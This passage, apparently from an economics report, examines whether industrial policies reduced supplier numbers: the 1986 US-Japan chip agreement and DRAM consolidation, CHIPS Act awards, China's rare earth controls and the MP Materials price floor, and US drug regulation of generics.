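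Flamm found that American sales in Japan rose across all types of chip, not just those in which American firms were strongest, such as microprocessors. This makes it more likely that the target had some effect, and less likely that sales rose only because Japanese buyers began to need more of the products American firms made best. But *Flawed Policy* notes that better American manufacturing, helped by a research consortium called Sematech, could also have raised sales in every category. The US Defense Department gave Sematech $100 million a year for five years from 1988.

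The agreement's price floors also covered EPROMs. Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor kept making these chips, and prices did not surge as they did for DRAM. Defenders of the agreement can cite this in its favor, but the American producers might have survived without help, and Japanese firms had less power to raise prices because their share of the EPROM market was much smaller. Irwin concludes that the agreement had little to do with the wider recovery of the American industry, which came from moving out of memory and into microprocessors and custom chips.

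The agreement had mixed results against its stated aims. By early 1987 it had ended what the US government called dumping in the American market, and later that year it did the same in most other markets. Foreign firms met the sales target about a year late. The agreement was also meant to make trade freer, but it did the reverse, since both governments ended up supervising prices or output. Neither government had set a goal for the number of DRAM makers, and that number fell mostly after the price floors had ended.

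### Korean entry and the fall in the number of firms

In the short run, the agreement probably increased the number of competitors. Samsung had entered DRAM production in 1983, before the dispute began, with technology licensed from Micron. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, argues that high prices and limited Japanese supply then sped up the growth of Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, though a change in customs categories makes the two figures hard to compare. Park likewise finds that the agreement may have let later entrants expand and compete to develop new generations of chips.

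The new Korean entrants were soon treated the same way as the Japanese. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against them, and the Commerce Department's preliminary figure for Samsung was 87%. Once the Korean firms supplied their own cost data, the figure fell to 0.74%. South Korea had offered to monitor its export prices and buy more American chips in exchange for a settlement, but Micron opposed the deal and the U.S. government ignored it.

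Japan's lead ended in the 1990s. Chuma and Hashimoto argue in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (2008) that Japanese companies kept developing advanced chips but were slow to reduce the cost of making them. By 1997 Micron had a 16-megabit DRAM with a fifth of the area of NEC's original 1991 version, while NEC's 1996 version was still 71% of the original size. Smaller chips cost less because more of them fit on each slice of silicon. DRAM prices collapsed in 1996. Fujitsu left the business in 1998, NEC and Hitachi combined their operations in 1999 to form Elpida, and Toshiba and Mitsubishi left in 2001 and 2002.

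The world's largest producers also merged or failed. Hyundai and LG (formerly Goldstar) combined their chip businesses in 1999 to create Hynix. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. By 2022 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 94% of DRAM revenue, according to the Potomac Institute's *Don't Forget About Memory*.

| Period | Share of the world DRAM market | Source |
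|---|---|---|
| 1978 | American firms 70%, Japanese firms under 30% | Irwin |
| 1986 | American firms 20%, Japanese firms 75% | Irwin |
| Until about 1990 | Japanese firms over 70% | Chuma and Hashimoto |
| 2000 | Samsung, Hynix, Micron and Germany's Infineon 80% together | Bown |
| About 2007 | Japanese firms about 10% | Chuma and Hashimoto |
| 2022 | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron 94% together | Potomac Institute |

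Even if the three leaders had equal shares in 2022, their HHI would have been about 2,900, roughly three times the level Flamm found for earlier generations.

### Would scale have left three firms anyway?

In Flamm's simulation of the one-megabit chip, the market had room for 14 firms when development costs were $250 million, but only nine when they were $500 million. With four firms, each would earn $2.9 billion before development costs, and with three, each would earn $5 billion. A development cost between those two figures would therefore leave exactly three firms.

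That is six to ten times the $500 million development cost at which nine firms survive. The calculation holds the size of the market constant, and in this version of the model earnings grow in proportion to demand. For development costs alone to reduce the industry to three firms, they would have had to rise six- to tenfold relative to the size of the market. This is possible, since building a chip factory can now cost more than $10 billion. But the simulation treats all firms as identical, so it leaves out the differences in manufacturing skill that Chuma and Hashimoto describe. The result also depends heavily on how firms learn. If experience helps a whole company rather than only the factory where it was gained, only three or four firms could have survived even in the 1980s.

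Irwin wrote in 1996 that large fixed costs and learning by doing leave room for only a few firms in memory chips. The timing of the Japanese exits points more to costs, prices and manufacturing skill than to the 1986 agreement. Most came after a price collapse, at least seven years after the price floors ended. The agreement could still have contributed by helping Korean firms become the low-cost rivals that later displaced Japanese ones.

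Government support sometimes kept firms in the market. During the slump after 2000, banks that the South Korean government had nationalised rescued Hynix. The United States, the European Union and Japan treated the rescues as subsidies and imposed duties in response. In 2002 Hynix's board rejected a plan to sell its memory business to Micron. If the banks had refused to help or the board had approved the sale, there might now be two large DRAM makers instead of three. The price floors of the 1980s may also have helped keep Micron in the market when most of its American rivals gave up.

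Having so few firms also made collusion easier. Infineon, Hynix and Samsung pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002 and paid American fines of $160 million, $185 million and $300 million. Bown points out that one part of the US government was prosecuting firms for setting prices too high at about the same time as another was imposing duties because prices were too low.

### The CHIPS Act of 2022

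In 1987 Taiwan's government contributed $100 million to a new company, TSMC, which makes chips that other firms design. Small design companies could then enter the industry without building a factory, but TSMC itself came to dominate advanced manufacturing. By 2022 factories in Taiwan and South Korea made essentially all of the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations. The US Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion to support manufacturing and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories.

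The Commerce Department's stated goals concerned places. It wanted at least two large clusters of leading-edge logic factories in the United States by 2030, along with competitive production of advanced DRAM. It said nothing of creating new chip companies. By the end of 2024 the department had made these large awards, each paid in stages as the company met its targets:

| Company | Headquarters | Award, up to | Main sites |
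|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | $7.9 billion | Arizona, Ohio, Oregon, New Mexico |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $6.6 billion | Arizona |
| Micron | United States | $6.2 billion | New York, Idaho |
| Samsung | South Korea | $4.7 billion | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | United States | $1.6 billion | Texas, Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | $1.5 billion | New York, Vermont |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | $0.5 billion | Indiana |

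The first four companies received about two-thirds of the manufacturing budget. All three makers of leading-edge logic chips (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) won awards, as did all three large DRAM makers. Choosing incumbents suited the goal, because no newcomer could have built a leading-edge factory by 2030. It also meant the programme could move production to another country without adding a supplier.

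TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and Intel started production there with its newest process in 2025. TSMC still introduced its own newest process in Taiwan. TSMC's share of revenue among companies that make chips for others rose from a little over half in early 2022 to about 70% in mid-2025, when Samsung's was about 7%. These figures exclude the chips Intel makes for its own products. Most of TSMC's growth came from AI and smartphone chips made in Taiwan, so American subsidies can't explain much of it. TSMC's Arizona factories make chip production less concentrated by country, but their output adds to the company's share.

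Even a successful revival of American chipmaking would leave the country heavily dependent on foreign partners, as the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* argues. It is too early to tell whether the country will meet its 2030 goals, but production in Arizona is progress towards them.

The government went further with Intel, which was losing money and struggling to find outside customers for its factories. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It took no board seat but received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel ever stopped owning a majority of its manufacturing business, which makes selling the factories more costly for Intel's other shareholders.

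Supporting Intel in this way favours a national champion, but it may preserve competition in the world market. If Intel stopped making leading-edge chips, customers could buy them only from TSMC or Samsung. The stake also gives the government a financial interest in one of the companies it subsidises, regulates and buys from, which could discourage rivals from investing in the United States.

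## Why did rare earth production stay concentrated after 2010?

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Manufacturers use them in small amounts, mostly in strong permanent magnets for products such as electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. China mined 97% of the world's supply in 2010, when it cut its exports and prices soared. The high prices led other countries to open or expand mines, and China's share of mining has since fallen to about 60%. But few refineries and magnet factories opened alongside the new mines. China still does roughly nine-tenths of the refining, and its share of magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94% in 2024.

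### Mining, refining and magnet-making

Miners crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths. Refiners separate the concentrate into oxides of the individual elements and turn those oxides into metal. Magnet makers then alloy the metal with iron and boron. Most of these magnets use neodymium and praseodymium, which companies often sell together as NdPr, and many also contain a little dysprosium or terbium.

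Separation is the most difficult part of refining. *Market Developments and the Economics of Rare Earths* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that the elements are so alike that separating them with solvents takes hundreds of sequential steps. The process also causes a lot of pollution. New refining capacity requires billions of dollars, years of regulatory approval and specialised engineers, yet the world market for rare earth oxides was worth only about $6 billion in 2024. In the entry model, fixed costs this large relative to the market leave room for only a few plants.

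Refiners also have to deal with products that few people want. Neodymium, praseodymium, terbium and dysprosium account for 96% of the value of all rare earth oxides but 23% of the weight. Much of the remaining weight is cerium and lanthanum, which bring in little money.

Bogmans and colleagues put China's share of "light" rare earths, which include neodymium and praseodymium, at 58% of mining, 88% of separation and 93% of refining into metal. For the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, China's share is 95% or more at all three steps. The mining figure for heavy rare earths counts Myanmar's output as China's, because Chinese companies invest in the mines there and process the ore.

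Counting only the rare earths used in magnets, the International Energy Agency puts China's 2024 share at 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. Those shares alone imply an HHI by country of at least about 3,600 for mining, 8,300 for refining and 8,800 for magnets. On these figures, magnet-making is slightly more concentrated than refining, which is often called the most concentrated step.

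The IMF economists still consider refining the tighter bottleneck. Chinese refineries process nearly all concentrate, wherever it was mined, while Japan, Europe and the United States already have magnet makers that could expand. But the IEA calls magnet production the main bottleneck, because companies outside China have planned so little of it. By 2035, refineries outside China could process about two-thirds of the rare earths mined there, but magnet factories could use only about one-third.

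Concentration at these steps also tends to sustain itself because equipment makers and experienced engineers gather where the industry already is, which makes building elsewhere slower and more expensive. Only one supplier outside China sells the equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a key technique for improving magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. According to the IEA, refineries for critical minerals in general cost between 20% and over 150% more to build outside the leading country, and about 50% more to run.

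### The 2010 restrictions and the price boom

Industrial policy had helped China gain its lead. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) describes how the government gave exporters tax refunds from 1985 and barred foreign investors from owning mines in 1990. Low wages, lax environmental rules and large deposits also helped. China's share of world output rose from 27% in 1990 to over 90% in 2008. Processing plants in France and Japan shut down, as did the Mountain Pass mine in California, the world's main source until the mid-1980s.

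Production was much less concentrated by firm than by country. The IMF's *The Economics of Rare Earths* (2026), a technical annex to the study by Bogmans and colleagues, describes the Chinese industry in 2006–2010 as many competing firms that had not yet consolidated.

China cut its export quotas by about 12% a year from 2005 to 2009. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard boats near disputed islands. Japan detained the captain, and China halted rare earth shipments to Japan. More export taxes and quotas followed in 2011. Prices rose about tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium.

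Investors funded two companies that promised supply from outside China. Molycorp owned Mountain Pass, and Lynas, an Australian company, was building a refinery in Malaysia. But new supply took years to arrive. Lynas did not begin producing oxides in Malaysia until 2013, and the new mines ran below planned capacity.

Rare earth prices began falling years before China lifted its quotas. The end of the quotas therefore can't have started the price collapse that preceded Molycorp's bankruptcy, as a common account claims. Prices peaked in the second half of 2011 and then declined for several years. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012, the WTO ruled against China in 2014, and China removed the quotas in 2015. Molycorp went bankrupt the same year, after more than three years of falling prices, though the end of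 the quotas may have made its position worse.

Alfaro and colleagues also write that prices stayed high for about five years. Both descriptions can be true if prices fell far below their peak but stayed above their 2009 level.

The decline has been attributed to looser Chinese restrictions, a little new foreign supply and lower demand. Because the quotas ended so late, lower demand probably mattered most at first. Japan's government worked with its manufacturers to use less of the metals, and the IEA reports that the country's total demand for rare earths fell 30% below its 2010 level.

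The new producers planned their plants when prices were very high but opened them after prices had fallen, and they had to compete with lower-cost Chinese companies. Mountain Pass resumed production in 2018 under a new owner, MP Materials, in which the Chinese mining company Leshan Shenghe held a non-voting minority stake. Until recently MP Materials shipped much of its concentrate to China for separation, so the reopened mine made mining less concentrated by country while supplying Chinese refineries.

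### How the restrictions affected manufacturers

China told the WTO that its export quotas were meant to conserve an exhaustible resource. A WTO panel rejected this and concluded that the quotas served industrial policy. Restricting exports of an input can help a country's own manufacturers, because they pay less for it than their foreign competitors do. Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the quotas had this effect.

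Researchers measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was to the rare earth shortage. For each of five elements, they multiplied the amount an industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard the element is to replace, then added the results. They compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018.

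In one comparison, the researchers collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to pick out those that help manufacturers use the elements more efficiently or replace them. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. In China, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

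Another comparison used the exports of the 50 largest economies. Outside China, the same difference in exposure went with export growth 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or nearly 3% over eight years. The effect was strong in Japan, weaker in Europe, and too small in the United States to distinguish from zero. Most of the gain came from larger quantities rather than higher prices. In China, exports from the more exposed industries grew more slowly than other exports, but that difference could be due to chance.

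Manufacturers find it hard to replace rare earths, so they spend more on them when prices rise. This makes inventions that reduce the amount they need more profitable. About a year after prices peaked, the South Korean company Daesung Electric applied to patent a position sensor that needs no rare earth magnets, and cited the price increase as its reason.

Demand for electric cars and wind turbines was also growing then, which could have increased patenting even without China's restrictions. But the surge in patents faded after 2015, when the restrictions had ended, although demand for those products kept growing. The researchers also allowed for each industry's total patents, subsidies and foreign demand. Their use of a language model to sort the patents is less convincing. Their own example of a patent that improves the use of rare earths covers rubber blends for golf balls, made with a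 neodymium catalyst, and it is hard to see how that reduces anyone's need for neodymium.

Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate whether China gained or lost overall, which comparisons between industries can't show. In the model, foreign buyers pay three times the Chinese price for rare earths. China's consumption rises by 0.03% and Europe's falls by 0.021%. If foreign firms could not innovate, China's would rise by 0.12% and Europe's would fall by 0.076%. The researchers set the strength of the innovation response to match their patent results, so the model is not independent evidence for those results.

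On this evidence, the restrictions did not give Chinese manufacturers the expected advantage, though China as a whole may still have gained slightly. The same inventions also hurt new mines and refineries outside China by reducing demand, which helped push down the prices that Molycorp and Lynas depended on.

### The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials

In April 2025, soon after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports in May were about 70% lower than a year earlier, and some carmakers temporarily stopped production. Exports recovered within months. In October China announced much wider controls, then in November suspended them for a year.

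In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with MP Materials, the only company that mines and processes rare earths on a commercial scale in the United States. *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience* (Deese, Khan and Reese, 2026) estimates the present value of each part of the agreement.

| Part of the deal | Terms | Estimated cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | At least $110 a kilogram for NdPr | Just over $1.5 billion |
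| Magnet purchases | A ten-year promise to buy from a planned factory in Texas, with a guaranteed minimum revenue | $280 million |
| Loan | $150 million to add heavy rare earth separation in California | $7 million |
| Equity | Preferred shares, plus the right to buy over 11 million common shares at $30.03 each | A gain of $360 million |

The support totals about $1.5 billion. It could be as low as $0.9 billion if rare earth prices rise very strongly, or as high as $2.7 billion if they don't rise at all. At $2.7 billion, it would equal about 45% of the value of MP Materials' likely output under the agreement.

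When the market price of NdPr is below $110 a kilogram, the government pays MP Materials the difference. At $55, for example, it pays another $55 a kilogram, or $55 million for every thousand tonnes. Buyers still pay the market price, whereas the 1986 floor on memory chips raised what buyers paid. Taxpayers bear the cost, and the NdPr floor doesn't push firms to hold back output together.

The government's equity gain is less solid than it looks because part of it, in effect, comes from the government's own subsidy. MP Materials' share price roughly doubled after the deal, largely because investors expected the price floor to bring in cash, and that made the government's right to buy shares at $30.03 valuable.

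Brian Deese, who directed President Biden's National Economic Council, and his colleagues object that the Trump administration's deal with MP Materials concentrates support on one firm and uses tools that other firms can't easily get. MP Materials now has a guaranteed price for its oxide and a guaranteed customer for its magnets. A newcomer would have neither, and would have to compete with MP Materials for investors and engineers.

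The price floor also works like the per-unit subsidy to one firm in the entry model, which drove out unsubsidised rivals. But MP Materials has no domestic rivals of commercial size, so any damage would come from deterring new companies.

Defenders of the deal can answer that without it there would be no new plant to compete with. Bogmans and colleagues found that many rare earth projects are not viable at recent neodymium prices of about $55 a kilogram. Molycorp's bankruptcy also gave lenders a good reason to avoid the industry. A government that wanted more American output quickly had only one company to turn to with a working mine and some refining experience. Deese and colleagues themselves accept that preserving a domestic producer makes a supply disruption less likely.

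This is a good argument for guaranteeing a price, but a weaker one for guaranteeing it to a single company chosen without competition. Deese and colleagues want Congress to authorise price insurance for the whole market, with contracts awarded by competition and limits on the volume covered. The IEA also thinks price guarantees suit strategic supply chains with few viable projects, if governments design them carefully, for example with competitive tenders. Under such a scheme, MP Materials might still win most contracts at first, but other companies would know how to apply.

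The US government has since supported other companies, though mostly through separate deals. In January 2026 it agreed to provide USA Rare Earth with grants, cheap loans and equity. According to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments and two government lenders have financed projects across the supply chain.

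Some of the money has gone abroad, giving Brazil a role in mining. However, Industrial Info Resources' *Brazil Rare Earth Mine Gets U.S. Backing Through US$1.55 Billion Offtake Vehicle* reports that a single buyer, a company backed by the US government, will take all the first-phase output of the country's Pela Ema mine. Deliveries under the 15-year contract had begun by November 2026, according to *Mineradora Serra Verde inicia entrega de terras raras aos EUA* (Bezerra, 2026).

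### Price floors and capital subsidies compared

A government can also pay part of the cost of building a refinery and let the owner sell at the market price. The IMF economists compared this subsidy with a price floor, using a model of the world market. In the model, the United States aims to get 25% of its refined rare earths from outside China by 2035, including from friendly countries, compared with 10% without new policies.

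| Policy | 25% target, United States acts alone | 25% target, all importing countries act | 50% target, United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy, as a share of building costs | 77.2% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Price floor, as a multiple of the market price | 2.42 | 2.2 | 5.64 |

Both policies have to be very generous because the market already has plenty of capacity. Each new refinery lowers the price that all refineries receive, which makes the next one harder to finance. A subsidised plant can therefore make an unsubsidised one less viable, even in another country.

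The capital subsidy costs the US government about $1.2 billion over the first decade, or 141% of one year's American spending on rare earths. In *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals*, Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues (2026) estimate that this falls to 96% of annual spending if all importing countries act together, because other countries then pay for some of the new refineries. They conclude that price floors are equally effective but cost more.

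A price floor also pays for output that would have existed anyway. Suppose a country has one refinery that produces 2,000 tonnes a year and wants another of the same size. If the floor is $55 a kilogram above the market price, the government pays the two refineries $220 million a year, half of it to the existing one. A capital subsidy would go only to the new one. But if the existing refinery would have closed without help, the payments to it are not wasted.

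A price floor spreads the cost over time, while a capital subsidy requires most of the money at the start. A price floor also protects the owner if prices collapse, a benefit the model leaves out because its firms know future prices. This protection mattered for Molycorp, which had a mine and a processing plant. A subsidy towards building them would not have raised the price of what they sold, though it could have helped by leaving the company with less debt.

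The model includes only one typical refiner per country, so it can't show whether either policy favours one firm over its rivals. Much depends on who qualifies. A price floor open to every producer would reward incumbents for their existing output, but it would also let newcomers borrow against a guaranteed price. A capital subsidy covering three-quarters of the cost would help newcomers most, if they could raise the rest and officials were willing to choose them.

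### Rare earth refining in 2025

The IEA found that new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia made rare earth refining modestly less concentrated by country in 2025. Refining of most other critical minerals became more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the leading country's average share of refining rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. For nickel, manganese and graphite, virtually all the growth in supply came from the country that was already the largest producer.

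The IEA credits targeted policy and investment support for the difference. This is plausible because companies outside China had little commercial reason to build refineries at recent prices. Export controls may also have helped by splitting the market. In the spring of 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which makes refining them outside China more profitable while the gap lasts.

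The MP Materials deal can explain only a small part of the change. The government made its first payment under the price floor in the last quarter of 2025, and the Texas magnet factory was still being planned. Most of that year's progress probably came from earlier investments, including the refinery Lynas opened in Malaysia in 2013, after prices had been falling for more than a year.

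## Has drug policy reduced the number of suppliers?

American drug policy has left some old medicines with fewer sellers, although regulators were trying to make those medicines safer, not to change the market. There is weaker evidence that the fees generic drug makers have paid since 2012 had the same effect. A tax credit drew drug factories to Puerto Rico without clearly reducing the number of companies. India's subsidies for drug ingredients have added factories, and the American drug tariffs of 2026 are too recent to judge.

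### The drive to test old medicines

Since 1938 American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 to show that it also works. Many older products stayed on sale without that proof. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, under which it encouraged makers to apply for approval and removed unapproved products, starting with the riskiest. The FDA also wanted patients to keep access to medicines they needed.

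Once one company had an approval, the FDA could order the others to stop selling until they had their own. The agency knew this would create temporary monopolies. In its 2011 guidance, quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020), it predicted "a period of de facto market exclusivity" for the first approved company.

The safety concerns were serious. FDA's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021) lists 665 reports of harm from unapproved quinine between 1969 and 2006, including 93 deaths. It also links carbinoxamine, an ingredient in some unapproved medicines for small children, to 21 deaths. Both drugs later regained competition, and by February 2021 buyers could choose among five approved quinine capsules, four of them generic (copies of the original brand), and six approved carbinoxamine products, five of them generic.

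### Colchicine

Colchicine, a treatment for the joint disease gout, went from several sellers to one. American companies had sold it as a tablet since the 19th century without FDA approval. In July 2009, Mutual Pharmaceutical won approval for its version, Colcrys, and received three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for a rare inherited disease. In October 2010, the FDA (2010) announced that it would act against all other single-ingredient colchicine tablets made from mid-November or shipped from December 30.

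The agency knew of 169 deaths associated with oral colchicine, some involving a dangerous interaction with a common antibiotic. The old tablets' labels generally lacked up-to-date safety advice. A new trial for Mutual's application found that a lower dose worked as well as the usual one with fewer side effects, so the policy did produce useful medical knowledge.

Competitors had begun to leave before the FDA's order. MDedge's *Unbranded Colchicine Getting Hard to Find* reports that URL Pharma, Mutual's parent company, sued them after the approval. Two of the three makers of unapproved colchicine named in the article had stopped supplying the American market by the end of April 2010.

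Prices rose more than tenfold. The figures below for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, come from a study by McCormick and colleagues, summarised in Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020). Only the Medicaid figures are adjusted for inflation and rebates.

| Year | Price per pill | What buyers were paying for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
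| 2008 | $0.24 | Unapproved tablets, Medicaid | Healio |
| 2010 | $0.44 | Unapproved tablets, national average | MDedge |
| 2010 | About $5 | Colcrys | MDedge |
| 2011 | $4.20 | Colcrys, Medicaid | Healio |
| 2015 | $4.66 | Colcrys and its authorised generics, Medicaid | Healio |

*Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (Ly, Giuriato and Song, 2023) followed gout patients with employer-sponsored insurance. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011, and patients' out-of-pocket share rose from about $7 to $39. Colchicine use fell 17% in the first year and 27% over the longer period, while emergency visits for gout rose 40%. The study had no comparison group, so other trends may explain part of the change in visits, but they can hardly explain the 17-fold price increase.

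Patents are the best rival explanation for the lasting high price. Mutual's exclusivity for gout ended in July 2012, yet the Medicaid price peaked in 2015. U.S. Pharmacist (2020) reports that Colcrys had patents running until 2029. More than six independent generics had FDA approval by 2020, but the only generics on sale were authorised ones, whose prices the brand-name companies set. The FDA's order probably still mattered after 2012, because without it doctors could have kept prescribing the old tablets.

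Vasopressin, a hormone hospitals use to raise dangerously low blood pressure, followed a similar course. According to RAPS's *Studies highlight role of US patent system*, Par Pharmaceuticals won approval in 2014, other makers had to stop, and Par then accumulated patents, the last of which expires in 2035. Par's monopoly ended much earlier because a federal court ruled in 2021 that a rival's generic would not infringe the patents.

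### Prices and shortages across the programme

Gunter and colleagues studied the 21 drugs approved under the FDA's Unapproved Drug Initiative up to June 2020. Healio's *FDA's Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021) reports that, for eight drugs that patients take themselves, the median number of makers fell from 5.5 before approval to 3 five years later. If the makers had equal market shares, this drop would raise the HHI from about 1,800 to 3,300. Prices rose for five of the eight drugs, and the median increase was 157%.

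Eight drugs is a small sample, and an old medicine with few patients may attract only one or two sellers anyway. The FDA gives the example of Daraprim, which it first approved in 1953. For reasons unrelated to the unapproved drugs programme, no other company obtained approval to copy Daraprim for years, even though it had no patent or exclusivity left. Its owner raised the price sharply in 2015, and a generic arrived only in 2020.

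An earlier study by Gupta and colleagues covered more drugs over a shorter period. As Mezher (2017) explains in *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices*, it compared the two years before the FDA acted, or a maker won approval voluntarily, with the two years after. Among the 26 drug classes with price data, the lowest average wholesale price rose by a median of 37%. The share of the 34 classes with a shortage rose from half to almost three-quarters, and the median shortage grew from 31 days to 217. Only two of the 19 approvals were based on new clinical trials.

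The FDA objected that the price estimates ignored inflation. But inflation of 2% or 3% a year would add only 8% to 13% over four years, so it can't account for most of a 37% rise. The agency also argues that approved makers have invested in more reliable production, which should prevent shortages. That may be true in the long run, once several makers have approval, but results were poor in the two years after an approval.

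In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, ended the programme. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Department of Health and Human Services' Announcement*, HHS blamed the programme for price increases, shortages and "artificial monopolies" over older drugs. In May 2021, under a new administration, the department withdrew the notice ending the programme, calling it legally and factually inaccurate. The FDA promised new guidance on how it would enforce the law.

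Congress has since used exclusivity to add sellers without removing existing ones. In 2017 it created a pathway for drugs with no more than one version on the market. The first new generic can win 180 days during which the FDA approves no further competitors, as Kho, Patel and Chahal (2025) explain in *US Food and Drug Administration Competitive Generic Therapy Approvals and Drug Competition*. Its maker loses this exclusivity if it doesn't start selling the drug within 75 days of approval.

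### Why makers of cheap generics leave

Generic versions of a drug are interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. Suppose five companies each run a sterile production line that costs $10 million a year, however much it produces. Each company sells 10 million vials a year at $2 apiece, and each vial costs another $1 to make, so every company just covers the cost of its line. A company that has already paid for its line will accept any price above $1 rather than lose a large contract. If buyers bargain the price down to $1.60, each company has only $6 million to cover its $10 million line. Two companies have to leave the market before the other three can break even, by selling almost 17 million vials each.

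Buyers save $20 million a year but have three suppliers instead of five. If contamination closes one line, a third of the supply disappears. The other two suppliers can replace it only if they have spare capacity, which they had little reason to pay for. A new supplier would need to build a line and win approval.

There is some evidence that drug policy has reduced the number of suppliers. Avalere Health (2024), a consultancy, cites a 2016 GAO warning that low profits on generic sterile injectables could cause manufacturers to leave the market. It adds that falling prices cut generic makers' revenue by $7 billion between 2014 and 2019. ASPE (2025), the health department's policy research office, counted 1,391 generic drug shortages and 600 brand-name ones, though generics are also more common. Half of all shortages involved injectable drugs. These figures don't show how many companies left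 the market, and quality problems in factories are another main cause of shortages.

### Fees for generic drug makers

Before 2012 the FDA lacked the money to review generic drugs quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization* puts the typical review at about 31 months and the backlog at more than 2,500 applications. In the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012, Congress let the agency charge the industry for faster reviews and more inspections. Manufacturers agreed to pay about $300 million a year (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018, *The generic drug user fee amendments*).

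Part of the money came from an annual charge on each factory, a fixed cost that burdens small producers most. If the charge were $200,000, a factory with $2 million in sales would pay 10% of its revenue, while one with $200 million would pay 0.1%. A company with two half-empty factories would also save a fee by closing one, even though the second was a useful backup. But faster reviews help newcomers, who earn nothing while they wait for approval, so the number of suppliers could rise or fall.

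Ernst Berndt, Rena Conti and Stephen Murphy found that the numbers of factories making active ingredients and finished drugs each fell by about 10% to 11% between 2013 and 2017. Most companies with generic approvals held fewer than five, while a few held hundreds or thousands. The economists concluded that generic manufacturing was becoming "increasingly concentrated and foreign".

Their figures can't show how much of this the fees caused. Generic prices were falling in the same years, which would have closed some factories anyway. The fee was slightly higher for foreign factories, so it can't explain why production moved abroad. The comparison starts in 2013, so it misses any factories that closed just before or soon after the fees began. But some of the factories that closed may have made very little and stayed open only because they were cheap to keep.

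When Congress renewed the fees in 2017, it reduced the factory fee for contract manufacturers, which make drugs for other companies, and stopped charging a factory until the FDA had approved a product made there. It also added an annual fee that rises with the number of approvals a company holds. These changes moved some of the cost towards the largest companies, but the factory fee remained.

### Puerto Rico and the saline shortage

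Section 936 of the US tax code was meant to help Puerto Rico's economy by attracting businesses to the island. It gave American companies a credit equal to the federal tax on certain income they earned there, in effect exempting that income (GAO, 1992).

Because the credit depended on profits rather than jobs, it was worth most to companies with very profitable products. At the 34% corporate tax rate of 1990, a plant that earned $100 million saved $34 million, whether it employed 50 people or 500. Drug companies could earn profits like that on patented medicines. They received about half of the programme's credits but provided about a fifth of its jobs. GAO's *Pharmaceutical Industry* also reports that companies were authorised to make 17 of the 21 most prescribed American drugs of 1990 in Puerto Rico.

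The Section 936 credit brought factories to Puerto Rico, but more of them were in one industry than a government trying to broaden the economy would have wanted. GAO's *Puerto Rico and Section 936* describes a continuing debate over how much the credit had helped development. Puerto Rico also offered its own tax breaks, so the federal credit was not the only attraction. In 1996, Congress decided to phase out the credit over ten years.

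In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to much of Puerto Rico, including factories owned by Baxter, a medical supplies company. These factories made many of the small bags of saline (sterile salt water) that American hospitals use to dilute medicines. Hospitals ran short for months, and the FDA let Baxter import bags from its factories abroad.

The connection between the tax credit and this shortage is weak. The credit had ended more than a decade earlier, and it was worth little to a maker of cheap saline. A plant with $2 million in profit would have saved less than $700,000 a year. Saline was also scarce before the storm, and a few companies supplied nearly all of it. In 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that was the country's largest source of intravenous fluids, and hospitals ran short again. Moving production from the island to the mainland would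 therefore not have solved the problem, but having more companies or more factories in different places would have.

### India's subsidies for drug ingredients

India exports $30.5 billion of medicines a year but still depends heavily on China for the raw materials, according to Business Today's *Pharma* (2026). In 2020 its government set aside 69.4 billion rupees, then just over $900 million, for companies that would make 41 essential products in India. The scheme ties payments to sales, so a company must produce something before it receives money.

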